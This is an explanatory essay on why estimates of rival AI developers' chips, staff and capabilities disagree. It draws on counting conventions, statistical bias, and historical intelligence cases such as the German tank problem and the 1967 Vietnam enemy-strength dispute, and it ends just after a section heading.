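# Estimating rival AI developers' compute, staff and capabilities when the counts are disputed

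## What does a count of a rival's resources measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers depend on specialised chips and scarce researchers, and they keep most details of both private. Governments, chip makers, research groups and the developers therefore estimate a rival's computing power ("compute"), its staff, and how many months its best model leads or trails. Estimates of the same rival often differ several-fold. Some of the difference comes from what the rival hides, and a good deal of it from people counting different things under the same name.

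Suppose a company has ordered 100,000 AI chips. Suppliers have delivered 80,000, technicians have installed 60,000, and the site has enough electricity to run 50,000. Serving paying customers takes 30,000 of those, which leaves 20,000 for training new models. Each of five totals (100,000, 80,000, 60,000, 50,000 and 20,000) is a correct answer to "how many chips does it have?", so two counts can differ by a factor of five without any error or dishonesty.

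Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked power and buildings ready to take them, as Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) reported. Chips sold also outnumber chips in operation worldwide. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, estimates cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. About 16 million of these were running at that date if chips take one quarter to get from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. This lag can change within a year. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as a matter of weeks by the end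 of the year.

### Chips, dies and operations

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 cm across, and prints circuits across it. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and seals the good ones into packages, as Grunewald and Phenicie describe in *How AI Chips Are Made*. An AI chip's package usually holds a processor and, beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. Some designs join two processor dies in one package.

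Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and that each package contains two, so buyers had received 3 million chips in the ordinary sense. Epoch's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gives 2.54 million. Counting dies instead of packages doubled the figure, a much larger difference than the roughly 15% gap between Epoch's estimate and the 3 million packages implied by Huang's count.

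Developers use chips mainly for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until the model performs well, and for inference, which is running the model to answer users. "Training" is a loose term because, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains, a long series of experiments comes before the run that produces a named model. The invented company might use its 20,000 free chips mostly for those experiments.

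The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the developer xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One chip running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s would need nearly 16,000 years to do that much work. A hundred thousand such chips would need 58 days at peak speed, or about 145 days if they averaged 40% of peak, so the number of chips alone does not determine the amount of training.

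### The choices inside a count

Anyone counting a rival's resources has to choose a counting convention, though few headlines state it. The convention specifies what is counted, the unit, the boundary, the date, and whether the result is a stock or a flow.

The choice of unit can change the apparent growth rate as well as the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster. *AI chips* also reports that the capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold in one year when measured in 8-bit arithmetic, and 4.6-fold over the same year when measured in agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks), which also depends on memory and communication between chips.

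The boundary of a count matters most when a developer rents its compute. Counting chips sold, Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI owned almost none. But Google rents much of its fleet to others and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts only what each laboratory used for its own research, training and inference, and puts OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents against 1.58 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead counts compute by location, using customs records and data on domestic production. It reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would count towards Malaysia's share.

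Dating errors matter more when an industry is growing fast. OpenAI disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At that pace, a figure six months out of date is too low by a factor of about 1.7. Fiscal years can also cause dating errors. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended in January 2025, so its "2025" revenue is almost entirely revenue from 2024.

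A count of resources can measure a stock, which is what someone holds on a given date, or a flow, which is what they make, buy or use over a period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. Ignoring retired chips, that year's additions were twice the opening stock and two-thirds of the closing stock, so treating the year's sales as the whole stock would miss a third of it. The additions were also 2.7 times those of 2024. "AI compute is growing 2.7 times a year" and "AI compute is growing three times a year" can therefore both be correct, the first for the flow and the second for the stock.

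Counts of staff and measures of capability also depend on what is counted. A headcount may cover every employee of a technology group or only those who train models, and it may or may not include contractors. The size of a capability lead in months depends on which test is used and on whether models are dated from completion or release.

### Definitions, uncertainty and bias

Two estimates of a rival's resources can disagree because the estimators use different definitions or are uncertain about the facts, or because one of them has a bias, meaning an error in the same direction each time. Collecting more data of the same kind, under a fixed definition, reduces only the uncertainty.

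The two estimators can agree on every fact and still publish different numbers if one counts the 80,000 chips delivered and the other counts the 50,000 with power. Reconciling their numbers requires converting one convention into the other, which more delivery records would not do. Vagueness within a single definition also limits how precise a count can be. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, calls this limit definitional uncertainty, meaning the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of a quantity, given how much detail its definition contains. For example, "OpenAI's compute" could include or exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI does not control those chips but shares in some of the revenue, and even complete records from both companies would not settle whether they belong in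 the count. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most.

Averaging more estimates does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose n estimates share a bias b and have independent random errors with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. As n grows, σ²/n approaches zero, but b² stays the same. The University of Liverpool's *Systematic uncertainty* defines systematic uncertainty as the gap between the true value and the mean of infinitely many measurements, which corresponds to b here.

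A large sample can even make things worse by making a wrong answer look precise. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with figures from the official vaccination portal. The larger survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents not drawn at random, overstated uptake by 37% on average. A designed survey of about 2,700 people overstated it by 14%. The portal exposed the error because it provided a different kind of evidence, which people estimating a rival's chips seldom have.

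A count can be biased even when its makers are honest. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, published a chart of national AI computing capacity in which the Chinese data covered only verified systems, and told readers to treat those data as lower bounds. Counting only verified systems tends to make the total too low. Whether estimators who stand to gain or lose by the answer bias it further is an empirical question, and the size of a disagreement is not enough to answer it.

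### Reading a median and an interval

Careful estimators publish a range. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 has a median of 1.58 million H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. Epoch produces such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every uncertain input at random, computes the total, and repeats this many times. Half of the simulated totals fall below the median, 5% fall below the interval, and 5% fall above it. For most of the intervals in Epoch's *AI chip sales*, the top is about twice the bottom.

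The 90% is how confident the estimator is that the interval contains the true figure, given a definition and a set of inputs. If the reader uses a different definition, or all the inputs are biased in the same direction, the true answer to the reader's question can lie well outside the interval. A figure without an interval isn't necessarily precise. Epoch AI says a missing interval means only that it has no probabilistic model for that figure.

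Overlapping intervals can also mislead readers about which company has more chips. If company A holds 30% of a stock of 4 to 8 million chips and company B holds 20%, then A has 1.2 to 2.4 million and B has 0.8 to 1.6 million. These ranges overlap, but A always has one and a half times as many chips as B, because both ranges reflect uncertainty about the same total.

Many ranges extend further above the median than below it because the estimates come from multiplying uncertain factors. An estimator without a direct count might multiply the number of data centres by the chips in each and then by the share of those chips that belong to the rival. If the best guess for the product is 100, each of the three factors might be equally likely to be half its best guess, equal to it, or double it. Doubling a factor adds more to the product than halving it removes, so the 27 equally likely combinations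 range from 12.5 to 800, with a median of 100 and a mean of about 159.

Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 has a long upper tail. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is 2.3 times the low end and the high end is 2.4 times the median, but in chips the high end is 940,000 above the median while the low end is only 370,000 below it. The midpoint of the range is therefore 945,000, far above the median, and a writer who reports "up to 1.6 million" is quoting a value that Epoch thinks unlikely. Epoch's interval for OpenAI, which starts from the company's own disclosure of its power capacity, lacks this tail and extends slightly further down than up.

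### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Chip makers know exactly how many chips they sell but soon lose track of where those chips go. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. AI developers know exactly how many chips they have and choose what to disclose, but they have to estimate their rivals' computing capacity like everyone else. For example, an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI.

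Governments can draw on customs files, export licences and intelligence, and can compel companies to answer questions, but they may publish only a number. When the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips far below analysts' figures, outsiders could only guess that it had counted a narrower category. Market analysts have contacts in the supply chain and sell their findings to investors, often without showing the model behind them. Research institutes such as Epoch AI publish their methods and uncertainty intervals, but much of their raw material comes from governments and analysts. Epoch says it relies heavily on the public part of analysts' work, and Federal Reserve staff in turn built their chart on Epoch's data. A government chart, an institute's database and an analyst's note may therefore agree because they all rest on the same observation.

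Investors use these figures to value companies, developers to argue for larger budgets, and governments to decide which chips a rival country may buy. Some rules depend directly on a count. American policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires a showing that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The result can depend heavily on which resource is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, so memory is a likely place for a shortage. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 has only 80, although their arithmetic speeds are similar, so counting the exports in H100-equivalents would miss most of that difference.

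## How have intelligence agencies counted forces and spending that an opponent hid?

Intelligence agencies have long estimated hidden forces and budgets, and governments have released many of the papers in which the agencies argued about the results. Estimates of German tank production, Soviet military spending and enemy strength in Vietnam were revised or disagreed by roughly a factor of two or more. German records survived the war and show how accurate each tank estimate was.

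### German tanks from serial numbers

Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how the Allies first estimated German war production. Some analysts projected pre-war output forward in line with British or American experience. Others took the German order of battle, a list of military units and their strength, and multiplied the number of units by the equipment each should have had. Neither method proved reliable. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports about individual factories that an analyst could find support for any output figure, and analysts fell back on whatever seemed reasonable.

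German manufacturers marked their equipment with serial numbers. In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began using these numbers to estimate production, first of tyres and then of tanks. The division got about 1,200 tank chassis numbers from log books, repair records, spare-parts catalogues and a few captured vehicles.

The method is simple if a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and if every tank is equally likely to turn up in the sample. Suppose the analyst has k numbers, of which the highest is m. N cannot be smaller than m, so the problem is to decide how far above m it lies. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) gives an argument based on gaps. The k numbers divide the range from 1 to m into k gaps, counting the one below the smallest number. These gaps hold the m − k numbers that the analyst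 has not seen, so their average size is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. In a random sample the gap above m should on average be as large as the others. Adding it to m gives the estimate:

N̂ = m + m/k − 1

Suppose the Allies capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The gaps before these numbers hold 18, 20, 1 and 17 unseen numbers, a total of 56 and an average of 14 per gap. The estimate is therefore 60 + 14 = 74 tanks.

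*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the same formula from probabilities. The chance that the highest number in the sample is exactly m is C(m − 1, k − 1)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, because the analyst must draw m and k − 1 of the m − 1 smaller numbers. Averaging over all values of m gives an expected maximum of k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Replacing the expected maximum with the observed m and solving for N gives the formula. In the example, if a factory had made 74 tanks, the average maximum in samples of four would be exactly 60.

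The variance of the estimate is (N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2)). For a sample of four tanks out of 74, the standard error is about 15 tanks. For large N, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tanks in the sample. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives a larger example, in which 15 serial numbers with a maximum of 242 lead to an estimate of 257 when the true total is 271.

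Clark and colleagues reprint a comparison for three months of the war:

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The conventional estimates of German tank production were between 4.5 and 8 times too high. The serial-number estimates were 39% too high for June 1940 and within 10% of the true figure for the other two months. This comparison slightly favors the serial-number method, because the embassy began its work only in 1943 and reconstructed its figures for 1940 to 1942. But official estimates of past production were still far too high when the first tank report appeared. Ruggles and Brodie report that the accepted figure for 1942 was about 18,000 tanks, compared with 3,400 from the serial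 numbers. They blame the excess on a myth of German invincibility that had grown out of the early victories in Poland and France.

They also compared the division's estimates for seven kinds of equipment with the records of the German armaments ministry. More than 90% of the estimates had errors too small to affect their usefulness, and the estimates with large errors were all too low.

The analysis took a good deal of work because the tank numbers did not run consecutively. German authorities assigned them in blocks of 100, started a new block for each new model and often left the old one unfinished. An analyst who assumed full blocks would have counted tanks that nobody built. The embassy's analysts tested whether the blocks were full by looking at the last two digits. If manufacturers had filled every block, about a quarter of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of the block.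 For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the first quarter and only 10% in the last. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how full the blocks were, then checked the result against engine numbers. Gearboxes were easier to analyse because manufacturers had numbered them in one or two unbroken series.

The sample was not random either. Many of the tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain, so aircraft tyres made up almost 60% of the sample but only about 15% of production. The analysts knew which kind each tyre was, so they could deal with this by treating aircraft and lorry tyres separately.

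In one case, analysts needed only two captured tanks to make a good estimate of German Panther production. Each Panther had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with the number of the mould it was made in. The analysts used these numbers to estimate how many moulds the tyre makers owned, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. They concluded that Germany could assemble 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the 276 shown in the records.

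This estimate assumed that tank assembly kept pace with the supply of wheels. A similar assumption failed for the V-1 flying bomb. Numbers marked on its components indicated that production was rising sharply, which did not fit the rate of launches. After the war, the analysts learned that the component figures had been right but a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly. An estimate of finished AI chips based on the supply of dies can likewise be too high if memory is scarce.

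A manufacturer can also defeat the method by numbering its products at random. After 1940, German firms replaced their names with three-letter codes for security, but they kept numbering their tanks in order.

### Soviet military spending in dollars and roubles

During the Cold War, Western analysts considered the Soviet Union's published defence budget far too small, so the CIA made its own estimate using what it called the building-block method. Its analysts listed Soviet forces and activities item by item, including soldiers, ships, missiles, fuel and construction, then multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results. They calculated a dollar total from what the United States would have paid for the same items. They calculated a rouble total from Soviet prices where they had them, and elsewhere converted dollar costs using ratios estimated from goods whose prices they knew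 in both currencies.

The two totals can rank the same forces differently. Suppose an eastern country has 4 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft, and a western one has 2 million soldiers and 2,000 aircraft. At western prices, a soldier costs $20,000 a year and an aircraft $20 million. The eastern forces cost $100 billion and the western forces $80 billion, so the east appears to spend 25% more. At eastern prices, a soldier costs 2,000 roubles a year and an aircraft 10 million. The eastern forces cost 18 billion roubles and the western forces 24 billion, so the east appears to spend 25% less. Each country uses more of what is relatively cheap at home, and the other country's prices make those items look expensive. Economists call this the index number problem, and better intelligence about the forces would not remove it.

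The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the CIA's dollar comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort because they valued a large army of poorly paid Soviet conscripts at the pay of American volunteers. An American pay rise would therefore increase the estimate of Soviet spending even if nothing had changed in the Soviet Union. The CIA acknowledged this effect but replied that the dollar figures measured the size of the Soviet effort, not its burden on the economy. It added that its rouble comparison for the late 1970s also showed the Soviet Union spending more than the United States, though by a smaller margin.

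In 1976 the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975* roughly doubled the agency's rouble estimate of Soviet military spending. It also raised the estimated defence burden, meaning military spending as a share of national output, from 6–8% to 11–13%. Most of the increase came from new information about Soviet prices. The CIA had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories and so had set the rouble cost of each weapon too low. Correcting those costs raised the estimated burden without implying that Soviet forces were larger.

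Critics such as William Lee, who had long argued that the CIA's figures were far too low, could fairly say that the agency had underestimated the economic burden for years. They could not conclude from the revision that it had missed half of the Soviet arsenal. The CIA had changed its prices, while its count of weapons and its dollar estimates stayed much the same. Higher costs could even be read as a weakness, since the Soviet economy was giving up more to produce the same forces. (Team B, a panel of outside experts who challenged the CIA in the same year, was mainly concerned with Soviet weapons and intentions.)

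No records have settled how much the Soviet Union spent on defence the way German archives settled the number of tanks. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave the defence budget as 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the previous official figure of 20.2 billion. But Soviet officials set weapon prices, so even with complete accounts economists would still have disagreed about what the weapons really cost.

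### Enemy strength in Vietnam

In 1967 the CIA and MACV, the American military command in Saigon, tried to agree on how many people were organised against them in South Vietnam. MACV, under General William Westmoreland, put the total at just under 300,000. In May the CIA told the State Department that it was probably around 500,000. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who had studied the question most closely, had estimated 600,000 in December 1966.

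Allied counts of the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam, had differed for years without anyone alleging deception. *Counting Victor Charlie* (Anderson, 2002) traces the differences between American and South Vietnamese estimates from 1961 to 1965. The two armies sorted enemy units into different categories and made their own assumptions about unit size, when a Viet Cong battalion could have anywhere from 300 to 600 men. The South Vietnamese also raised their totals abruptly after successful enemy attacks. After a series of raids in February 1964, their estimate rose from about 34,000 to 147,000.

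By 1967 the Americans were dividing the enemy into five groups. Main and Local Forces were the regular combat units, including those from North Vietnam. Administrative services were the troops who supported them. The guerrillas were armed fighters outside the regular units, and the political cadre ran the Communist organisation. The irregulars were village self-defence militia, secret self-defence militia and an organisation called Assault Youth. The labels had changed over time, as earlier reports had used "irregulars" for guerrillas and militia together.

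MACV and the CIA also had different standards of evidence. The CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), an internal paper answering Adams's later accusations, distinguishes an order of battle from an estimate. For an order of battle, analysts count an enemy unit only when they have firm proof, such as prisoners or a certain number of documents from its headquarters, so the total is conservative and usually out of date. For an estimate, they add a judgement about the units they have probably missed. In June 1966 the CIA thought looser criteria alone might raise MACV's figures by a third.

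The evidence for the militia and guerrillas was especially old. MACV's count of 112,760 had not changed for more than a year and a half. George Allen, a senior CIA analyst on Vietnam, said MACV was still relying on a rough guess his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962. By January 1967 the CIA's Office of National Estimates had found captured documents that suggested there were 250,000 to 300,000.

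### Why MACV left out the militia

MACV regarded the enemy as a military force of combat units, their support troops and armed guerrillas. Its officers argued that the militia were part-time and too varied for a single category, that there was too little evidence to count them, and that they mattered little to the fighting. This view has merit, because a total counts a village militiaman the same as a regular infantryman, though nobody would expect them to fight equally well. The CIA accepted MACV's definition as a reasonable measure of the combat threat, and conceded in its background statement that a total would have been deficient without an explanation of these differences.

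The CIA nevertheless wanted the militia in the estimate, because the United States was trying to defeat the whole insurgency. Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's commander, had given guerrillas and militia an important strategic role. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, pointed to evidence that the Viet Cong often gave irregulars combat tasks. The CIA's Saigon station added that people under Viet Cong control did part-time the work that full-time, uniformed soldiers did in the allied armies. The allied count included every supply clerk, so leaving those people out made the two sides hard to compare.

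The two organisations could have resolved this part of the dispute by publishing one total for combat forces and another for the insurgency, but MACV also had to consider how a larger number would look. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA, former agency officer Ford quotes a cable that General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, sent on 20 August 1967. Abrams calculated that including the two kinds of self-defence militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, compared with the 299,000 that MACV had given the press. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the increase. He recommended leaving the militia out.

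MACV had also been predicting that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. A large upward correction to the estimate of enemy strength would have made that prediction hard to defend, even if it reflected better counting rather than more recruits.

MACV's own figures show that omitting the militia kept its total down. The CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968) lists MACV's estimates before the 1967 negotiations as 116,552 regulars, 25,753 support troops, 39,175 political cadre and 112,760 guerrillas and militia combined, for a total of 294,240. At the September conference, MACV proposed 65,000 for the guerrillas alone and gave no number for the militia. It more than doubled its cadre estimate, to 85,000, and made small increases elsewhere. The new total was 298,000, less than 4,000 above the old one. Subtracting the 65,000 guerrillas from the old combined figure leaves about 48,000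 militia. If MACV had kept them, its total would have been about 346,000.

### The compromise in Saigon

Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, needed an agreed figure for SNIE 14.3-67, a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which states the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. When drafting sessions in Washington ended without agreement, he sent Carver to Saigon in September 1967 with a team that included Adams.

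Carver soon cabled that the talks were getting nowhere because MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". He concluded that Westmoreland had in effect told his staff to keep the total below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the civilian side of the war effort under Westmoreland, told Carver that any number for the irregulars would produce a politically unacceptable total of more than 400,000. After three days of argument, Carver gave way and agreed to publish no number for the irregulars.

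The CIA's background statement sets out the positions before and after the conference:

| Category | CIA and other Washington agencies, August draft | MACV | Conference agreement | Final SNIE 14.3-67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and Local Forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
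| *Military force, subtotal* | *221,000–281,000* | *213,000* | *224,000–249,000* | *223,000–248,000* |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | No figure | Not quantified | Not quantified |
| **Total** | **431,000–491,000** | **298,000** | **299,000–334,000** | **298,000–333,000** |

The August draft exceeded MACV's total by 133,000 to 193,000. The irregulars account for 120,000 of that gap, or 62% to 90%. The two sides nearly agreed on the regular combat forces, and MACV's figure for guerrillas lay within the CIA's range. Most of the numerical disagreement in September was therefore about whether to count the irregulars.

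Adams accused the CIA of accepting the military's numbers. The CIA replied in its background statement that MACV had changed its numbers too. This is true for the military force, where the agreed subtotal was 11,000 to 36,000 higher than MACV's original figure. But the agreement lowered the bottom of the range for political cadre and dropped the irregulars from the count, so the low end of the final total was 298,000, the same as MACV's original total.

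Accounts differ on why Carver gave way. Adams and Komer both said Helms had ordered him to accept a deal. The CIA's background statement denies that a cable with such an order existed, and Carver said he had proposed the deal himself. Helms told an interviewer in 1992 that he did not remember sending an order. He said he had wanted the issue out of the way and that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they settled on. Carver knew he was expected to return with an agreement, whether or not Helms sent the cable.

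SNIE 14.3-67, published on 13 November 1967, noted that the militia might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966 and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than its military force. The CIA later cited these passages as proof that it had hidden nothing. Ford thinks they were unlikely to counter the impression left by the table of apparently firm numbers at the front of the document. Readers can easily lose track of the categories even in Ford's own summary, which gives the final total as at most 208,000, almost 100,000 below the previous year's estimate. That figure counts only the regulars and guerrillas. With the administrative services and political cadre, the total was between 298,000 and 333,000.

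While the agencies were still finishing SNIE 14.3-67, MACV announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. A CIA officer working on the estimate had objected to the draft announcement because it implied that the CIA and MACV agreed when they did not. On 21 November, eight days after the estimate appeared, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy's forces were steadily declining.

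The choice of categories also affected how quickly the enemy appeared to shrink. In its 1968 memorandum, the CIA complained that MACV subtracted all reported enemy deaths from the military force alone, although some of the dead belonged to groups MACV did not count. If an army with 250,000 counted soldiers and 150,000 uncounted militia suffered 40,000 deaths in proportion to their numbers, the counted force would lose 25,000 people, but this method would subtract all 40,000. After the Tet Offensive, the Communist attack on cities across South Vietnam that began at the end of January 1968, MACV added about 20,000 North Vietnamese soldiers to its count and still reported a net fall of about 21,000.

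By March the CIA had abandoned the compromise. It estimated enemy strength before the offensive at 515,000 to 600,000, and attributed most of the increase to people earlier estimates had omitted rather than to new recruits. MACV still refused to quantify the militia.

### Deliberate understatement or a different definition?

CBS broadcast Adams's accusations in January 1982 in the documentary *The Uncounted Enemy*, and Westmoreland sued for libel. The trial began in October 1984 and produced a large body of testimony and declassified documents. Westmoreland withdrew the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, so the court never decided whether MACV had falsified its figures.

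Several of Westmoreland's former subordinates testified against his position. General Joseph McChristian, his intelligence chief until mid-1967, and Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who had headed the order-of-battle section, both said they had known the 300,000 ceiling was artificial. Their testimony agrees with what others recorded at the time. Allen said Hawkins told him in July 1967 that he privately believed the total was around 500,000 but had to stay within the command's limit. According to Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended MACV's figure in Saigon, later admitted that he had never believed it either. Allen was a party to the dispute, so his recollection of private remarks is weaker evidence than the cable in which Abrams, on MACV's own side, gave the press as the reason for leaving out the militia.

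The political scientist James Wirtz defended MACV in a 1991 article, arguing that MACV and the CIA defined an enemy combatant differently and that the fighting at Tet suggested MACV's count of combat forces had, if anything, been too high. Carver also thought that the Communists' inability to follow up the offensive supported the figures he had agreed to in Saigon. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysis in 1967, thought the evidence for the higher total was too weak to justify insisting on it. Adams's colleagues at the CIA broadly agreed that MACV's figure was too low, but most did not share his confidence in a particular number.

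The historian Edwin Moïse, whose annotated bibliography covers the trial records, rejects Wirtz's explanation as a misunderstanding and calls the suggestion that MACV had counted too many fighters preposterous. The affidavits he lists give good reason to doubt that definitions fully explain the dispute. Marshall Lynn, who estimated enemy supply units for MACV, was ordered to lower his figures in late August or early September 1967. Norman House reported pressure not to recognise new enemy units. Joseph Stumpf of the CIA went to Vietnam that December to check MACV's recruitment figures and found that commanders were forcing them down. CBS's lawyers gathered this evidence for their defence, and other officers testified for Westmoreland. But MACV agreed that supply troops and regular units should count, so a disagreement about militia cannot explain pressure to lower those figures.

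MACV's claim that nobody could count the militia is also hard to reconcile with its own earlier work. In May 1967 McChristian sent Komer a joint study with the South Vietnamese that gave much higher numbers for guerrillas and for both kinds of self-defence militia. Those numbers may have been uncertain, but MACV could have published them as a range.

Moïse is more critical of how CBS interpreted the evidence. He thinks the programme established that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates, but was wrong to suggest that the president did not know about the problem. Ford's documents support him on the president's knowledge. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had warned Lyndon Johnson that the press would seize on the earlier underestimate, and Helms told Johnson that he had considered not publishing SNIE 14.3-67. The press, the public and officials who saw only the agreed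 table were the most likely to be misled.

The militia's low fighting value was a good reason to list them separately, and MACV could have defended a combat total that excluded them. But their low fighting value does not explain why the sum of all the categories had to stay below 300,000. Abrams, Komer and Hawkins each gave or reported a reason for that limit, and none of those reasons depended on the number of militia.

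## How are unlike chips added up into one figure for compute?

Most analysts who count AI chips use the speeds that manufacturers publish to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, then add up the results. They can therefore avoid a problem with totals of enemy strength in the Vietnam War, which counted a village militiaman the same as a regular soldier. But a chip has several speeds, and the choice between them can change a total several-fold.

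### The H100-equivalent

To convert a batch of chips, the analyst divides the chip's peak speed by the H100's peak speed at the same precision and multiplies by the number of chips. For a mixed fleet with n₁ chips of speed s₁, n₂ chips of speed s₂ and so on:

H100e = n₁ × s₁/s(H100) + n₂ × s₂/s(H100) + …

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers, according to *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, can do 296, or 15% as many. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s. At that ratio, they equal 223,658 H100 equivalents (H100e).

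Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) changes how much each type of chip appears to matter. ChinaTalk estimates that the H20 makes up about three-quarters of the AI chips that China has legally imported, but less than half of their total compute in H100e.

### Precision and sparsity

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses for each number. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The H100's peak speed is 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits, and only 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* explains that many scientific simulations need 64 bits because rounding errors can accumulate. Language models tolerate rounding much better, so developers can train them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and run some with 4-bit numbers.

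A chip's H100e is the same at 16 and 8 bits if the chip, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits. Nvidia's older A100 does, so it has about 32% of the H100's speed at either precision. But Google's TPU v4 runs at 275 TFLOP/s at both, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits.

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so other chips can't be compared with it at 4 bits. Nvidia's newer B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200's 4-bit speed as 9,000 TFLOP/s, which is 4.5 times the H100's fastest speed. The higher ratio is fair only if the AI model still works well enough at 4 bits.

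Nvidia also publishes "sparse" speeds. Its chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring numbers in the model are zero, and the sparse rating includes the skipped multiplications. It is therefore double the "dense" rating, although many models do not have zeros in the right places. The two ratings are easy to confuse because the H100's sparse 16-bit speed is the same as its dense 8-bit speed. The technical notes *Memory-Bound Inference*, for example, list the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is the sparse rating. Dividing a dense 16-bit total by that number would give half the correct number of H100s.

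Chips rarely reach even their dense rating, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a rival's chip has 77% of the H100's peak speed. If the H100 achieves 40% of its peak in training and the rival's chip achieves 30%, the rival's chip is worth only 0.58 of an H100. Much of the shortfall can come from software. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by the venture-capital firm Wing, describes a case in which better software raised the output of the same hardware 19-fold. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice, so counting the chips at their rated speed may overstate Huawei's compute.

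### Why an H20 can match an H100

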